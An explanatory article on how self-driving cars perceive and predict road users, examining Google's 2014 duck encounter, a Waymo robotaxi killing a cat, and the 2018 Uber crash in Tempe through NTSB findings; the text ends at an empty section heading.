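# Self-driving cars in unusual situations: what documented failures show about perception and risk

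## How a self-driving car recognises things and predicts what they will do

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driving. Its automated driving system consists of sensors, software and on-board computers. Google began developing such a system in 2009, and the project later became the company Waymo. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's fleet had reached 3,000 vehicles by February 2026 and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week.

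Three kinds of vehicle use this kind of technology. A test car carries a safety driver, a trained employee who takes over when needed. A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, so no one on board is responsible for catching its mistakes. An ordinary car with a driver-assistance system can steer and brake itself, but the person in the driver's seat has to supervise it the whole time.

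Every self-driving car has to work out, many times a second, what is on the road and where those things are about to go. The textbook method does this in a series of stages. Developers have since merged several of them, but their names are still useful for describing what went wrong in an incident.

### One pedestrian, stage by stage

Suppose a car is doing 25 mph, about 11 metres a second, when a woman steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. At that speed the car will reach her in a little under three seconds.

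The car first has to determine where it is. In a 2015 TED talk transcribed by HOPE English, Chris Urmson, who directed Google's project, explained that the software does this by lining up a stored map with the sensor data. It then adds whatever is on the road at that moment. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still describes the map as a kind of memory, which lets the computer focus its processing on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

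A self-driving car uses three types of sensor to observe its surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, so they can capture the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar sends out radio waves. It is good at measuring speed and works through rain, fog and dust that would obscure a camera's view. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to map the shape of the surroundings in three dimensions.

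Detection finds the parts of the data that belong to one object and puts a box round them, for example a box 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, 30 metres ahead at the right-hand kerb. Classification gives the box a type, often as a set of probabilities (say, 90 per cent pedestrian and 7 per cent cyclist). Tracking links the box to boxes from earlier moments, which gives the object a history and therefore a speed. Urmson put the rate of decisions at roughly ten a second. A pedestrian walks about 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so an error of 5 centimetres in her position would throw off a speed calculated from two successive boxes by about a third. Tracking therefore needs several rounds before the speed settles, and the speed of an object that has only just come into view is unreliable.

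Engineers call all these stages together perception. Perception produces a list of objects, each with a position, size, speed and type. Prediction then estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. It estimates, for example, that the woman will probably be in the middle of the lane in about two seconds, though she may stop or step back. Planning uses those forecasts to choose the car's path and speed. Urmson remarked that the final output is just two numbers, one for the steering and one for the brake or accelerator.

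Planning software can work with some uncertainty in the recognition and prediction results it receives. Urmson gave the example of a pedestrian who might be about to step out. A self-driving car can slow down and gather more data, but he argued that a driver-assistance system cannot, because nobody would accept a car that braked unexpectedly in ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, June 2015* (2015) gives the rule that Google's test cars should slow down when it is unclear what something is or how it will behave, and stop when in doubt. Under that rule, a car can respond safely to something its software has not identified.

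### Knowing that something is there

Lidar makes such a response easier. A laser pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit a surface 30 metres away, so the car can measure the distance to an object without recognising it. In one of Urmson's recordings, a cyclist was not yet visible in the camera picture, but a few laser dots already showed where he was. However, a thin object reflects few pulses, and a few dots are weak evidence of what an object is.

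A single camera image does not record distance. An object's height in the image depends on its real height divided by its distance, so a 1.1-metre child standing 11 metres away and a 1.75-metre adult standing 17.5 metres away appear equally tall. A camera-only system has to infer distance from where a person's feet meet the road, how the image shifts as the car moves, the overlap between cameras, and the usual size of that type of object. Because the last cue depends on recognising the object, software that misidentifies something may also misjudge how far away it is.

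Tesla's driving network uses only cameras, with no radar, lidar or high-definition maps, according to a summary of *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), a talk by its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. Waymo maintains that cameras alone are not enough and cites its 200 million miles of driving as proof. Those miles are evidence that a car with cameras, radar and lidar can work, but they can't show that a car without lidar could not. Both companies have also already invested money in the designs they are defending.

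### Why the label matters

Under Google's 2015 rule, the software also classified every moving object as a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, so that it could use the type to make reasonable predictions about how the object would move.

Even if the sensors correctly measure the position and walking speed of the woman at the kerb, the software's forecast depends on how it labels her. If it labels her a pedestrian, it predicts that she will cross the lane. It would expect a cyclist to probably turn and ride along the edge of the road, and a vehicle to follow a lane, since cars do not move sideways. If it labels her a fixed object, it predicts that she will stay at the kerb. Only the pedestrian forecast gives the car a strong reason to brake, although all four use the same measurements.

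Researchers deliberately produced this error in *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2022) by training a prediction model only on human-labelled vehicles. The model predicted fast, vehicle-like paths for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Adding automatically generated labels for all other moving objects corrected the errors in the example scenes the paper shows.

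Part of the trouble is that information is lost between perception and prediction. According to *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021), most forecasting methods used only the most probable object type from perception and discarded the other possibilities. If an object was rated 51 per cent likely to be a cyclist and 49 per cent likely to be a pedestrian, the prediction stage treated it simply as a cyclist. Passing on all the probabilities improved forecasts for objects whose type was in doubt, without reducing overall accuracy.

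Even when a car labels a road user correctly, it can still predict their movement badly. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) tested four prediction models, from a simple one that assumes constant velocity to two that use information about the road, on the faults that real vehicles produce: missing road information, late detections and noise. Prediction error rose by as much as 1,445 per cent. Training the models on similar faults reduced the worst increase to 87.5 per cent. These are worst cases, and the models are older than the ones now on the road, but the experiment shows how a modest flaw in a model's input can cause a large error in its prediction.

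### How the systems of 2025 and 2026 differ

Developers now train a few large networks to do what many specialised modules used to do. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main parts:

- A *sensor fusion encoder* combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It puts out a set of objects, together with embeddings, which are long rows of numbers whose meaning the network has learned in training.
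- A *vision-language model*, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets the camera images as a scene. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle: the lane past it may be physically clear, but the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.
- A *world decoder* takes in the output of both and produces forecasts for other road users as well as a path for the car.

One Waymo network does both prediction and planning, which the textbook describes as two stages. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) lists both "agent predictions" and "driving actions" among the network's outputs.

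In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says that Waymo's network now learns for itself what to record. Waymo gave few details, but the article suggests that some of the numbers it records may indicate whether an object is a fire truck or a tree trunk, while others may capture subtler information, such as the position of a pedestrian's head and legs. An odd-looking pedestrian no longer has to be put in one of three categories, but the network still describes her using what it learned from other people, and that description may fit her badly.

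Tesla trains a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. In a 2025 post reproduced on the blog qwagrox, Elluswamy argued that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined", and that human values are easier to learn from data than to write as code. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) describes Alpamayo, an open model for developers that uses video, navigation inputs and the car's recent motion to produce a path and a written reason for it.

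Understanding AI considers the contrast between the companies overstated. "End-to-end", Tesla's term for its approach, strictly describes a training method that uses errors in the final driving decision to adjust every part of the network. Waymo trains its three parts this way too. However, Waymo's system still produces an explicit list of objects, so its engineers can check when investigating an incident whether the woman at the kerb was on it. A single network may not produce such a list, and a written explanation helps only if it reflects what actually produced the path.

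Waymo's vision-language model covers the widest range of unusual situations, but Waymo acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space. The car therefore relies on the faster encoder in the last second before a collision. Waymo has also added a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. According to the company's 2025 description, this kind of check is possible because the system represents objects explicitly. If the layer has no other source of information, it would miss anything the system had not represented as an object.

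### Rare, unfamiliar and out of bounds

Developers call a situation an *edge case* when they consider it rare or at the limit of what they designed the system to handle. Waymo's example of a rare and dynamic scenario is a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway.

The *long tail* is the very large number of rare situations a car could meet. If 10,000 kinds of odd event each happened once in a million miles, a car would meet one of them every hundred miles on average. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it would meet each kind about four times a week.

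*Out-of-distribution* means unlike the data a model was trained on. An out-of-distribution object need not be rare. Pedestrians are common on city streets, but they were out-of-distribution for the 2022 model that was trained only on vehicles.

The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. According to the NTSB, the independent US accident investigator, the Uber test car in the 2018 Tempe crash could drive itself only on designated routes the company had already mapped. A company can use such limits to exclude roads and weather much more easily than people. The woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in 2014 was on a street in Mountain View, where Google was testing its cars.

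### Hazards with nothing broken

Car makers have long had a standard for malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, the ISO 26262 series, which covers failed components and software bugs. But a car can also endanger someone when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, every sensor may work and the software may run exactly as written, but the system may still mistake a woman at the kerb for a signpost.

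The goal of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can lie in the specification, because nobody wrote down what the car should do, or in performance, because the system does the specified job too poorly. The 2021 draft gives as examples a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, an algorithm that copes badly with variations in sensor input, and a decision that differs from what people expect. The standard applies to driver assistance as well as full automation.

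The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. A scenario is unknown if the developers have not considered it, even though many human drivers may meet it every week. Developers can test a known hazardous scenario directly, and then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They cannot write a test for a scenario they have not thought of, so they look for unknown hazardous ones through long road trials, simulation and monitoring of cars in service. Once they find one, the cars need an update to handle it, according to a guide to the standard by the consultancy Validas.

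### Remote help and stopping

When a driverless car cannot resolve a situation, it can request remote assistance from staff who answer questions or suggest a path. Waymo has about 70 of these staff on duty worldwide at any time and says they give advice, which the car's software may reject. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, addressed to US senator Edward Markey, Interiano (2026) described the same arrangement for Aurora's driverless trucks. Tesla told Markey that, as a last resort, its staff can also drive a car directly, at no more than 10 mph. A Waymo request takes seconds to answer, which is too slow to help the car avoid a pedestrian who has just stepped out. The companies say their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office says an NTSB investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

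If a car cannot safely continue its trip, even with help, it should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state. The robotaxi company Zoox gives an automated pullover as an example and says its vehicles can do this without a connection to staff. The remaining risk depends on where the car stops, because stopping in a traffic lane exposes people to different dangers than stopping at the roadside.

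### Four questions for each case

An account that a car "failed to recognise" something can refer to several quite different failures. Four questions separate them.

1. Was it detected? The sensors and software may have registered nothing at the spot, or registered it too late.
2. Was it identified? A detected object can carry the wrong type, or none.
3. Was its behaviour predicted? The forecast can be wrong even when the type is right, because people and vehicles do unexpected things.
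4. Was the response right? A car may slow down safely for something it has not identified, and it may also drive into something it has identified correctly.

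## The woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck, 2014

In 2014 a Google test car in Mountain View, California, came upon a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck around the road with a broom. No account mentions a collision. Google's managers retold the story for years as an example of a scene no programmer could have planned for.

The car was a test vehicle, not a robotaxi. Johnson (2014) reported in the San Jose Mercury News article *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* that Google was testing about 20 vehicles, mostly in Mountain View. They were hybrid Lexus cars with radar, cameras and a rooftop laser. California required someone on board who could take control. On Johnson's ride, one employee sat in front ready to take the wheel while another watched the computer data. According to a news story reproduced on the site TechYes, a Google driver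 was also in the car during the duck encounter.

### What the car did

The earliest account is Johnson's article of 25 November 2014, so Thornton (2016), in *Google self-driving car encounters unexpected test scenario*, must be wrong to date the encounter to 2015. Urmson, the project's director, described it in his 2015 TED talk and again that July at a symposium in Michigan. Government Technology covered the symposium in *Google Tests Autonomous Cars for ‘Weird Situations’ on Surface Streets*. John Krafcik, the project's chief executive, told the story at an industry congress in January 2016, and WardsAuto reported his version.

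| Account | What the woman was doing | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson, November 2014 | Flailing a broom at a duck and chasing it around the street | Stopped and "refused to go farther" |
| Urmson's TED talk, 2015 (HOPE English transcript) | Chasing a duck in circles | Slowed down and drove safely |
| Urmson in July 2015 (Government Technology) | Going back and forth after a duck that had run across an intersection | Urmson gave the general approach: wait and let the scene play out |
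| Krafcik, January 2016 (WardsAuto) | Steering rough figure eights, broom in hand | Waited until the way was clear, then drove on by itself |

These accounts could all describe one sequence, in which the car slowed, stopped, waited and drove on. But just after the anecdote, Johnson reported that Google's cars could still become "bewildered" and shut down, and that researchers then had to take the wheel and press the accelerator. He did not say whether they had to do this for the duck. If they did, Krafcik's version is wrong on the most important point, which is whether the car handled the situation without human help.

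The accounts don't settle this, and they leave open how long the car waited, whether it stopped completely, and how its software classified the woman or the duck. Every version seems to trace back to Google, which had an interest in a story where its car behaved well. Some of the reporting was also careless. WardsAuto put Google's test driving at about 13 million miles, ten times the 1.3 million that Korosec (2016) gave in *Humans Saved Google’s Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents* the same month.

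The woman's purpose is uncertain. According to Fortune (2016), Urmson later said she was using the broom to chase the duck out of the middle of the street. If so, she was probably trying to save it from being run over.

### Slowing down without understanding

Krafcik said that Google had not written any code for such a scene. The car relied on Google's 2015 rule of slowing down when unsure and stopping when in doubt. Waymo's post from that year applies the rule to situations the cars had never encountered, and adds that they should be prepared for odd behaviour even from objects they have identified as vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians.

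Suppose the car is travelling at 25 mph and the woman is 40 metres ahead. The car's sensors register a box 1.3 metres tall moving at 1.5 metres a second, with a much smaller box next to it. Neither box fits well into the three types: vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The woman should be classed as a pedestrian, but her wheelchair rolls and turns like a small vehicle, and the duck fits none of the three.

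If the software labels her a pedestrian, it predicts that the lane will soon be clear, because at her speed she needs a little over two seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. But she turns back. The software then predicts that she will leave on the other side, and that prediction also fails when she turns again.

A human onlooker would see that she is following the duck. The software doesn't need to recognise this, as long as it detects that its forecasts keep failing or that the objects match no type well. Either is a reason for doubt, and the rule is to slow down when in doubt. A car braking moderately from 25 mph, at 4 metres per second squared, stops in about 16 metres, which would leave it 24 metres short of her. It can then wait until both boxes have left its path, and a wrong forecast does no harm while it is stopped.

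Urmson called the ability to notice such scenes "anomaly detection" at the SXSW festival in March 2016. According to Fortune, he said the car only has to detect that something is out of the ordinary, then slow down and let events run their course, even if it does not recognise the situation. He gave several other examples, including a man who rolled onto a car's hood and ran away. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, March 2016* (2016) describes another, in which half a dozen people leap-frogged through traffic in front of a test car. Google's cars had never encountered this before, but the company says the car behaved safely.

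Urmson's second explanation relies on experience rather than caution. According to CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*, he used the duck chase to illustrate how a car in an unusual situation can generalise from the whole fleet's data. By 2015 that data covered hundreds of thousands of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The chase as a whole was new, but the cars had plenty of data on people moving at walking pace.

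The rule works only if the sensors detect the object, the software identifies its prediction as uncertain, and the car has enough time to brake. Whether sensors detect a seated person as reliably as a standing one needs to be tested. If the software wrongly assigns high confidence to a prediction that the woman is about to leave the lane, the rule will not slow the car. A slow-moving person in the open road makes all three conditions easy to meet.

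### The cost of waiting

Government Technology notes that a human driver might have watched the woman and the duck for a moment, spotted a safe opening and gone through it, while the Google car would wait until its sensors registered nothing in the way. The human has an advantage because someone who understands that the woman is chasing the duck can watch the duck to predict where she will go next.

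On a quiet street, stopping causes a short delay. But according to Johnson, Google's researchers conceded that their cars might stop in situations they could not handle and strand their passengers. The company was already trying to make its cars less cautious. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led the team that fixed problems found in testing, said that if a car always yields, "basically everybody will just stomp on you all day." Google therefore had its cars follow other vehicles on freeways more closely than some driver-training manuals recommend, and inch forward at four-way stops when it was their turn.

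Government Technology also argues that extra caution creates a new risk, since other drivers may not expect it. By July 2015 Google's cars had been in 14 minor accidents in more than 1.8 million miles of testing, and the company maintained that its cars had caused none of them. The article's example supports the argument poorly, because the Google car in the video Urmson showed stopped only when the vehicles in front of it had stopped, and the driver behind failed to notice. Any careful driver would have stopped there. The argument applies better to a car that stops where no other driver would, and stopping at a rail crossing or in front of an ambulance can itself do harm.

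### Cones, school buses and police officers

The duck took up only a few seconds of Urmson's TED talk. According to the HOPE English transcript, he also showed a car moving to the right because a line of cones closed off the left, while other road users moved through the same construction zone. He explained that the software has to recognize a police car by the flashing light on its roof and treat a school bus differently from other vehicles. The car should stop when a police officer stands in the road and continue when the officer signals it to go. In another clip, the car reacted to a bird flying across in front of it.

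In these scenes, the software has to identify the object correctly and apply the traffic rule that goes with it, as well as drive cautiously. A car that only slows down for a school bus may still pass it illegally, and one that stops for a police officer has to recognise the signal to move again.

Google chose the clips, so they are evidence that its cars could handle such scenes at least once, but they can't be used to estimate how often the cars mishandled them.

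### When Google's drivers had to take over

California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report its disengagements, the occasions when a driver took over because the technology failed or because safety required it. Google's first report, filed in December 2015, covers September 2014 to November 2015. In that period, its cars drove themselves 424,331 miles on public roads, and the report lists 341 disengagements under two causes.

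In 272 of the 341 takeovers, the software had detected a fault in the technology. The car alerted the driver with a light and a sound, and the driver took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond, according to Korosec. At 25 mph, a car covers about nine metres in that time. In the other 69, the driver took control for safety reasons, an average of one every 6,150 miles.

Google then replayed each of the 69 in a simulator to work out what would have happened without the driver. The car would have touched nothing in 56 cases and made contact with another object in 13, two of which involved traffic cones. Google judged its own software at fault in 10 of the 13, and another driver's reckless behaviour caused three.

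Cones are common on American roads, and Urmson's talk had shown a Google car steering past a row of them. Evidently, a system can pass cones in one place and be on course to hit one somewhere else. The simulated results are estimates, because they depend on assumptions in the simulator about how everyone else would have moved.

Eight of the 13 simulated contacts came from the period's first 54,000 miles or so, and only five from the 370,000 miles that Google drove in 2015, so the rate fell from about one in 7,000 miles to one in 74,000. The distance between detected faults rose from 785 miles to 5,318. In 2016 the project, by then called Waymo, reported 124 disengagements of all kinds in 635,868 miles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, or about one every 5,100 miles, compared with one every 1,250 in the first report.

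These rates depend on where the cars drive as well as how good they are. Urmson warned that the number of incidents might rise again as Google drove its cars on denser streets, in worse weather and at different times of day. A cautious safety driver will also take over more often than a relaxed one.

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog drew a harsher conclusion from the same numbers. It asked how Google could propose cars without a steering wheel when its technology had handed control back to the driver 272 times and drivers had felt compelled to step in another 69 times. It also called on Google to publish any video of the incidents, which would have let outsiders check Google's judgments about fault and see what the cars had nearly hit.

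### A cat under a robotaxi

The duck in Mountain View stayed where the car's sensors could detect it, but Kit Kat, a cat who lived in a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco, moved to where a Waymo robotaxi's sensors could not detect him. The robotaxi ran over him as it pulled away from the kerb shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025.

Waymo first said that the cat had "darted" under the car as it was leaving. But Mission Local (2025) reported that video from the shop's security camera shows Kit Kat under the car, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car moved. Two witnesses said he had sat in front of it for five to eight seconds before that.

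A passer-by, Meg Brigman, crouched at the front of the car and tried to lure Kit Kat out, but he retreated towards the back, according to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025). She moved away, the car drove off within seconds, and a rear tyre hit him. Waymo later said it had left Brigman out of its statement to avoid suggesting that she was to blame.

A Waymo spokeswoman confirmed to the newspaper that the cars have no sensors on their underside. She said the cars have no blind spots around them but, as with a human driver, no view of the road beneath. If so, the sensors could detect Kit Kat while he sat in front of the car but not once he had gone underneath. Waymo's statements do not make clear whether the software ever registered him. It seems to have registered Brigman, because the spokeswoman said the car left once Brigman had moved out of its path.

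Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that Waymo's cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She added that self-driving cars have no memory. That is too strong as a general claim, since tracking keeps a history of each object and Waymo's current system combines sensor data over time. But she may well be right about this case, because remembering for 25 seconds that a cat is under the car is much harder than keeping track of a cyclist who passes behind a parked van.

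Google's old rule might not have saved the cat. Under that rule, the car is cautious when something in view is unclear, and by the time this car left, nothing in view was in the way. The remaining clue was Brigman kneeling and peering under the car, and she believes a human driver who saw that would have stopped to ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting what a passer-by will physically do, but that this one probably could not recognise that her crouching might signal a problem. Brigman had no quick way to alert it, because the only official channel for people outside the car was a QR code that led to a web page with contact details.

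### Dogs, and another duck

Self-driving cars have hit other animals in San Francisco. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (Guzman, 2023) describes a collision near a homeless encampment in May 2023. Waymo's filing with the state called that collision "unavoidable", according to Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat*, which is a judgement about the car's response rather than what it detected. Six weeks later a robotaxi from Cruise, a rival company, injured a Labrador. About a month after Kit Kat's death, another Waymo hit a small, unleashed dog. Waymo acknowledged that its car had "made contact" with the dog, and its spokeswoman told The New York Times that the dog had died. Human drivers kill hundreds of animals in the city every year, and Changing Lanes points out that the first three cases are too few to support a statistical conclusion.

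In March 2026 a self-driving car killed a duck in Austin, Texas. Like Google's car, it was a test car with a safety driver at the wheel. Avride, the company testing it, described the crash in NHTSA's *Report 31101-14654* (2026), a crash report that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator. The car was driving itself at 15 mph on a clear morning when it approached a duck lying in the road, continued straight and hit it.

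In *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (Axios, 2026), a resident said the car did not slow down or stop after hitting the duck. He also said it had run a stop sign beforehand, which Avride denied.

The crash report does not include what the sensors or software registered. At 15 mph a car can stop in less than six metres, so it could probably have stopped if the software had identified the duck in time. The software may have missed the duck, since a bird lying flat reflects few laser pulses, or it may have detected something and classed it as a harmless object, such as a paper bag. Developers can make a car brake for smaller and less certain objects, but it will then brake unnecessarily more often, a trade-off that Urmson had described in his TED talk. The safety driver did not prevent the collision either.

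Avride paused its tests around the nearby lake and later excluded the surrounding streets from its operating area, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1678*. This keeps its cars away from those ducks but doesn't change how the software responds to ducks elsewhere.

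## The pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The scene was fairly ordinary, with Herzberg walking across a dry, lit road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not plan to slow down until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

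The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a safety driver at the wheel. It ran 2018 software that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing, so the robotaxis of 2026 may not share its faults. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on data the car recorded. Older accounts differ slightly because they rely on the preliminary findings of May 2018. For example, KJZZ (2018) reported that the car detected Herzberg six seconds before impact and determined that it needed to brake urgently 1.3 seconds before impact.

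### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at just under the 45 mph limit, and Herzberg was crossing from the median on its left. Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
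| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch; along the left lane when the vehicle label holds |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
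| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible. The system registers an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
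| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | The safety driver turns the wheel, which switches the system off |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed by about 5 mph, mostly because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

### How a new label wiped out her movement

Uber's software gave most objects a likely goal as well as a label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path. But whenever the label changed, it discarded those positions. Without them, it had no estimate of Herzberg's speed, so after most changes it predicted that she would stay where she was.

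The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Uber's software was therefore less likely to brake for an object it could not identify, which was nearly the opposite of Google's rule for doubtful cases.

*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the crash to pose a diagnostic problem, because the wrong forecast could have come from a fault in the prediction software or from the wrong labels it received. The recorded timeline suggests that both contributed. The bicycle label held from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, while Herzberg walked nearly two metres sideways. The software had those positions but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Its assumption about bicycles seems to have outweighed the sensor measurements.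 Keeping her history through every change of label would have helped, but may not have been enough.

### What her motion alone would have shown

Based on the recorded speeds, the car travelled about 110 metres between first detecting the pedestrian and hitting her. The NTSB puts the distance at about 350 feet, or 107 metres.

It also gives enough detail to forecast Herzberg's path without using the label. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb when radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, which, judging by the lane widths, began about 20 feet from the kerb. She had therefore covered about 10 feet (3 metres) in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walking pace of roughly 1.8 metres a second.

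At that moment the car was 74 metres from the point of impact and would reach it in about 3.7 seconds. If the pedestrian kept walking at the same speed, she would be 6.5 metres further on by then. The left lane was 4.1 metres wide, so she would be 2.4 metres into the car's lane, slightly right of its middle. The damage to the car was also slightly right of centre.

The estimate leaves a good deal of room for error, since any walking speed between about 1.1 and 2.2 metres a second puts her in the car's lane when it arrives. A real system would have had noisier data, and lidar had tracked her for only 1.3 seconds. Still, projecting her motion forward would have given a usable warning almost four seconds before the car reached her.

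Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian if it had started braking at least 2.2 seconds before the impact.

A car that ignored labels altogether and assumed everyone would keep moving in a straight line would brake needlessly for many people who walk up to the kerb and stop there. That problem did not arise with Herzberg, who was already well out in the road.

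### No allowance for crossing away from a crosswalk

Uber's software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict from a person's measured speed that they would cross, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

The NTSB gives two explanations that don't quite match for why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, it says she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. In its analysis, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk, and that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. The bicycle at her side may have contributed by changing her outline.

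Uber had good reason to expect people to cross the road there. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day on about 500 feet of the road, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. Brick paths across the median looked like a walkway, though signs told people to use the crosswalk 380 feet to the north.

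In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg noted that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections and nearly 75 per cent happen in darkness. A person crossing a road at night is a common and well-known hazard that is hard to call an edge case, but Uber's designers had left it out.

### A second without braking

Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder or more suddenly than its limits allowed. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path and gave the safety driver time to take over. It did not alert the driver when that second began.

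After the one-second delay, the system calculated whether the maximum permitted braking could still prevent the crash. If so, it braked that hard. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking briefly because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that wasn't there and the car made an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre. Unnecessary hard braking can also cause crashes. Other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times between September 2016 and March 2018, though that count doesn't show how often sudden braking was the cause. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression could be reasonable on technical grounds, but objected to combining it with a design that ruled out hard braking when it could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it.

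The system therefore classified the crash as unavoidable based on a braking limit that Uber had set. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash, and it had to brake at roughly 8.5 metres per second squared to stop in that distance. Uber's limit was 7, but Tempe police calculated that the Volvo could average about 9 on that road. Even at that rate, a brief lag in the brakes would have kept the car from stopping in time.

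Even so, if the car had braked immediately at the maximum rate Uber allowed, with a looser limit on how quickly braking could build up, it would have been travelling at less than 25 mph when it reached her. Instead, the system suppressed braking until the car was about three and a half metres from her.

### The safety driver and the Volvo's own brakes

Uber relied on the safety driver to take over in such an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records show no interaction at that point.

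Herzberg was probably visible earlier than the car's video suggests, despite the widespread impression that she came out of the dark. She appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour and found visibility considerably better than in the recording. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar clothes, standing with a bicycle near the median, from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

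The Volvo also came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own systems switched on. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 runs the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and came from the company that made the system, so it may be too favourable. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result when it drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the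 dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### What the NTSB named as the cause

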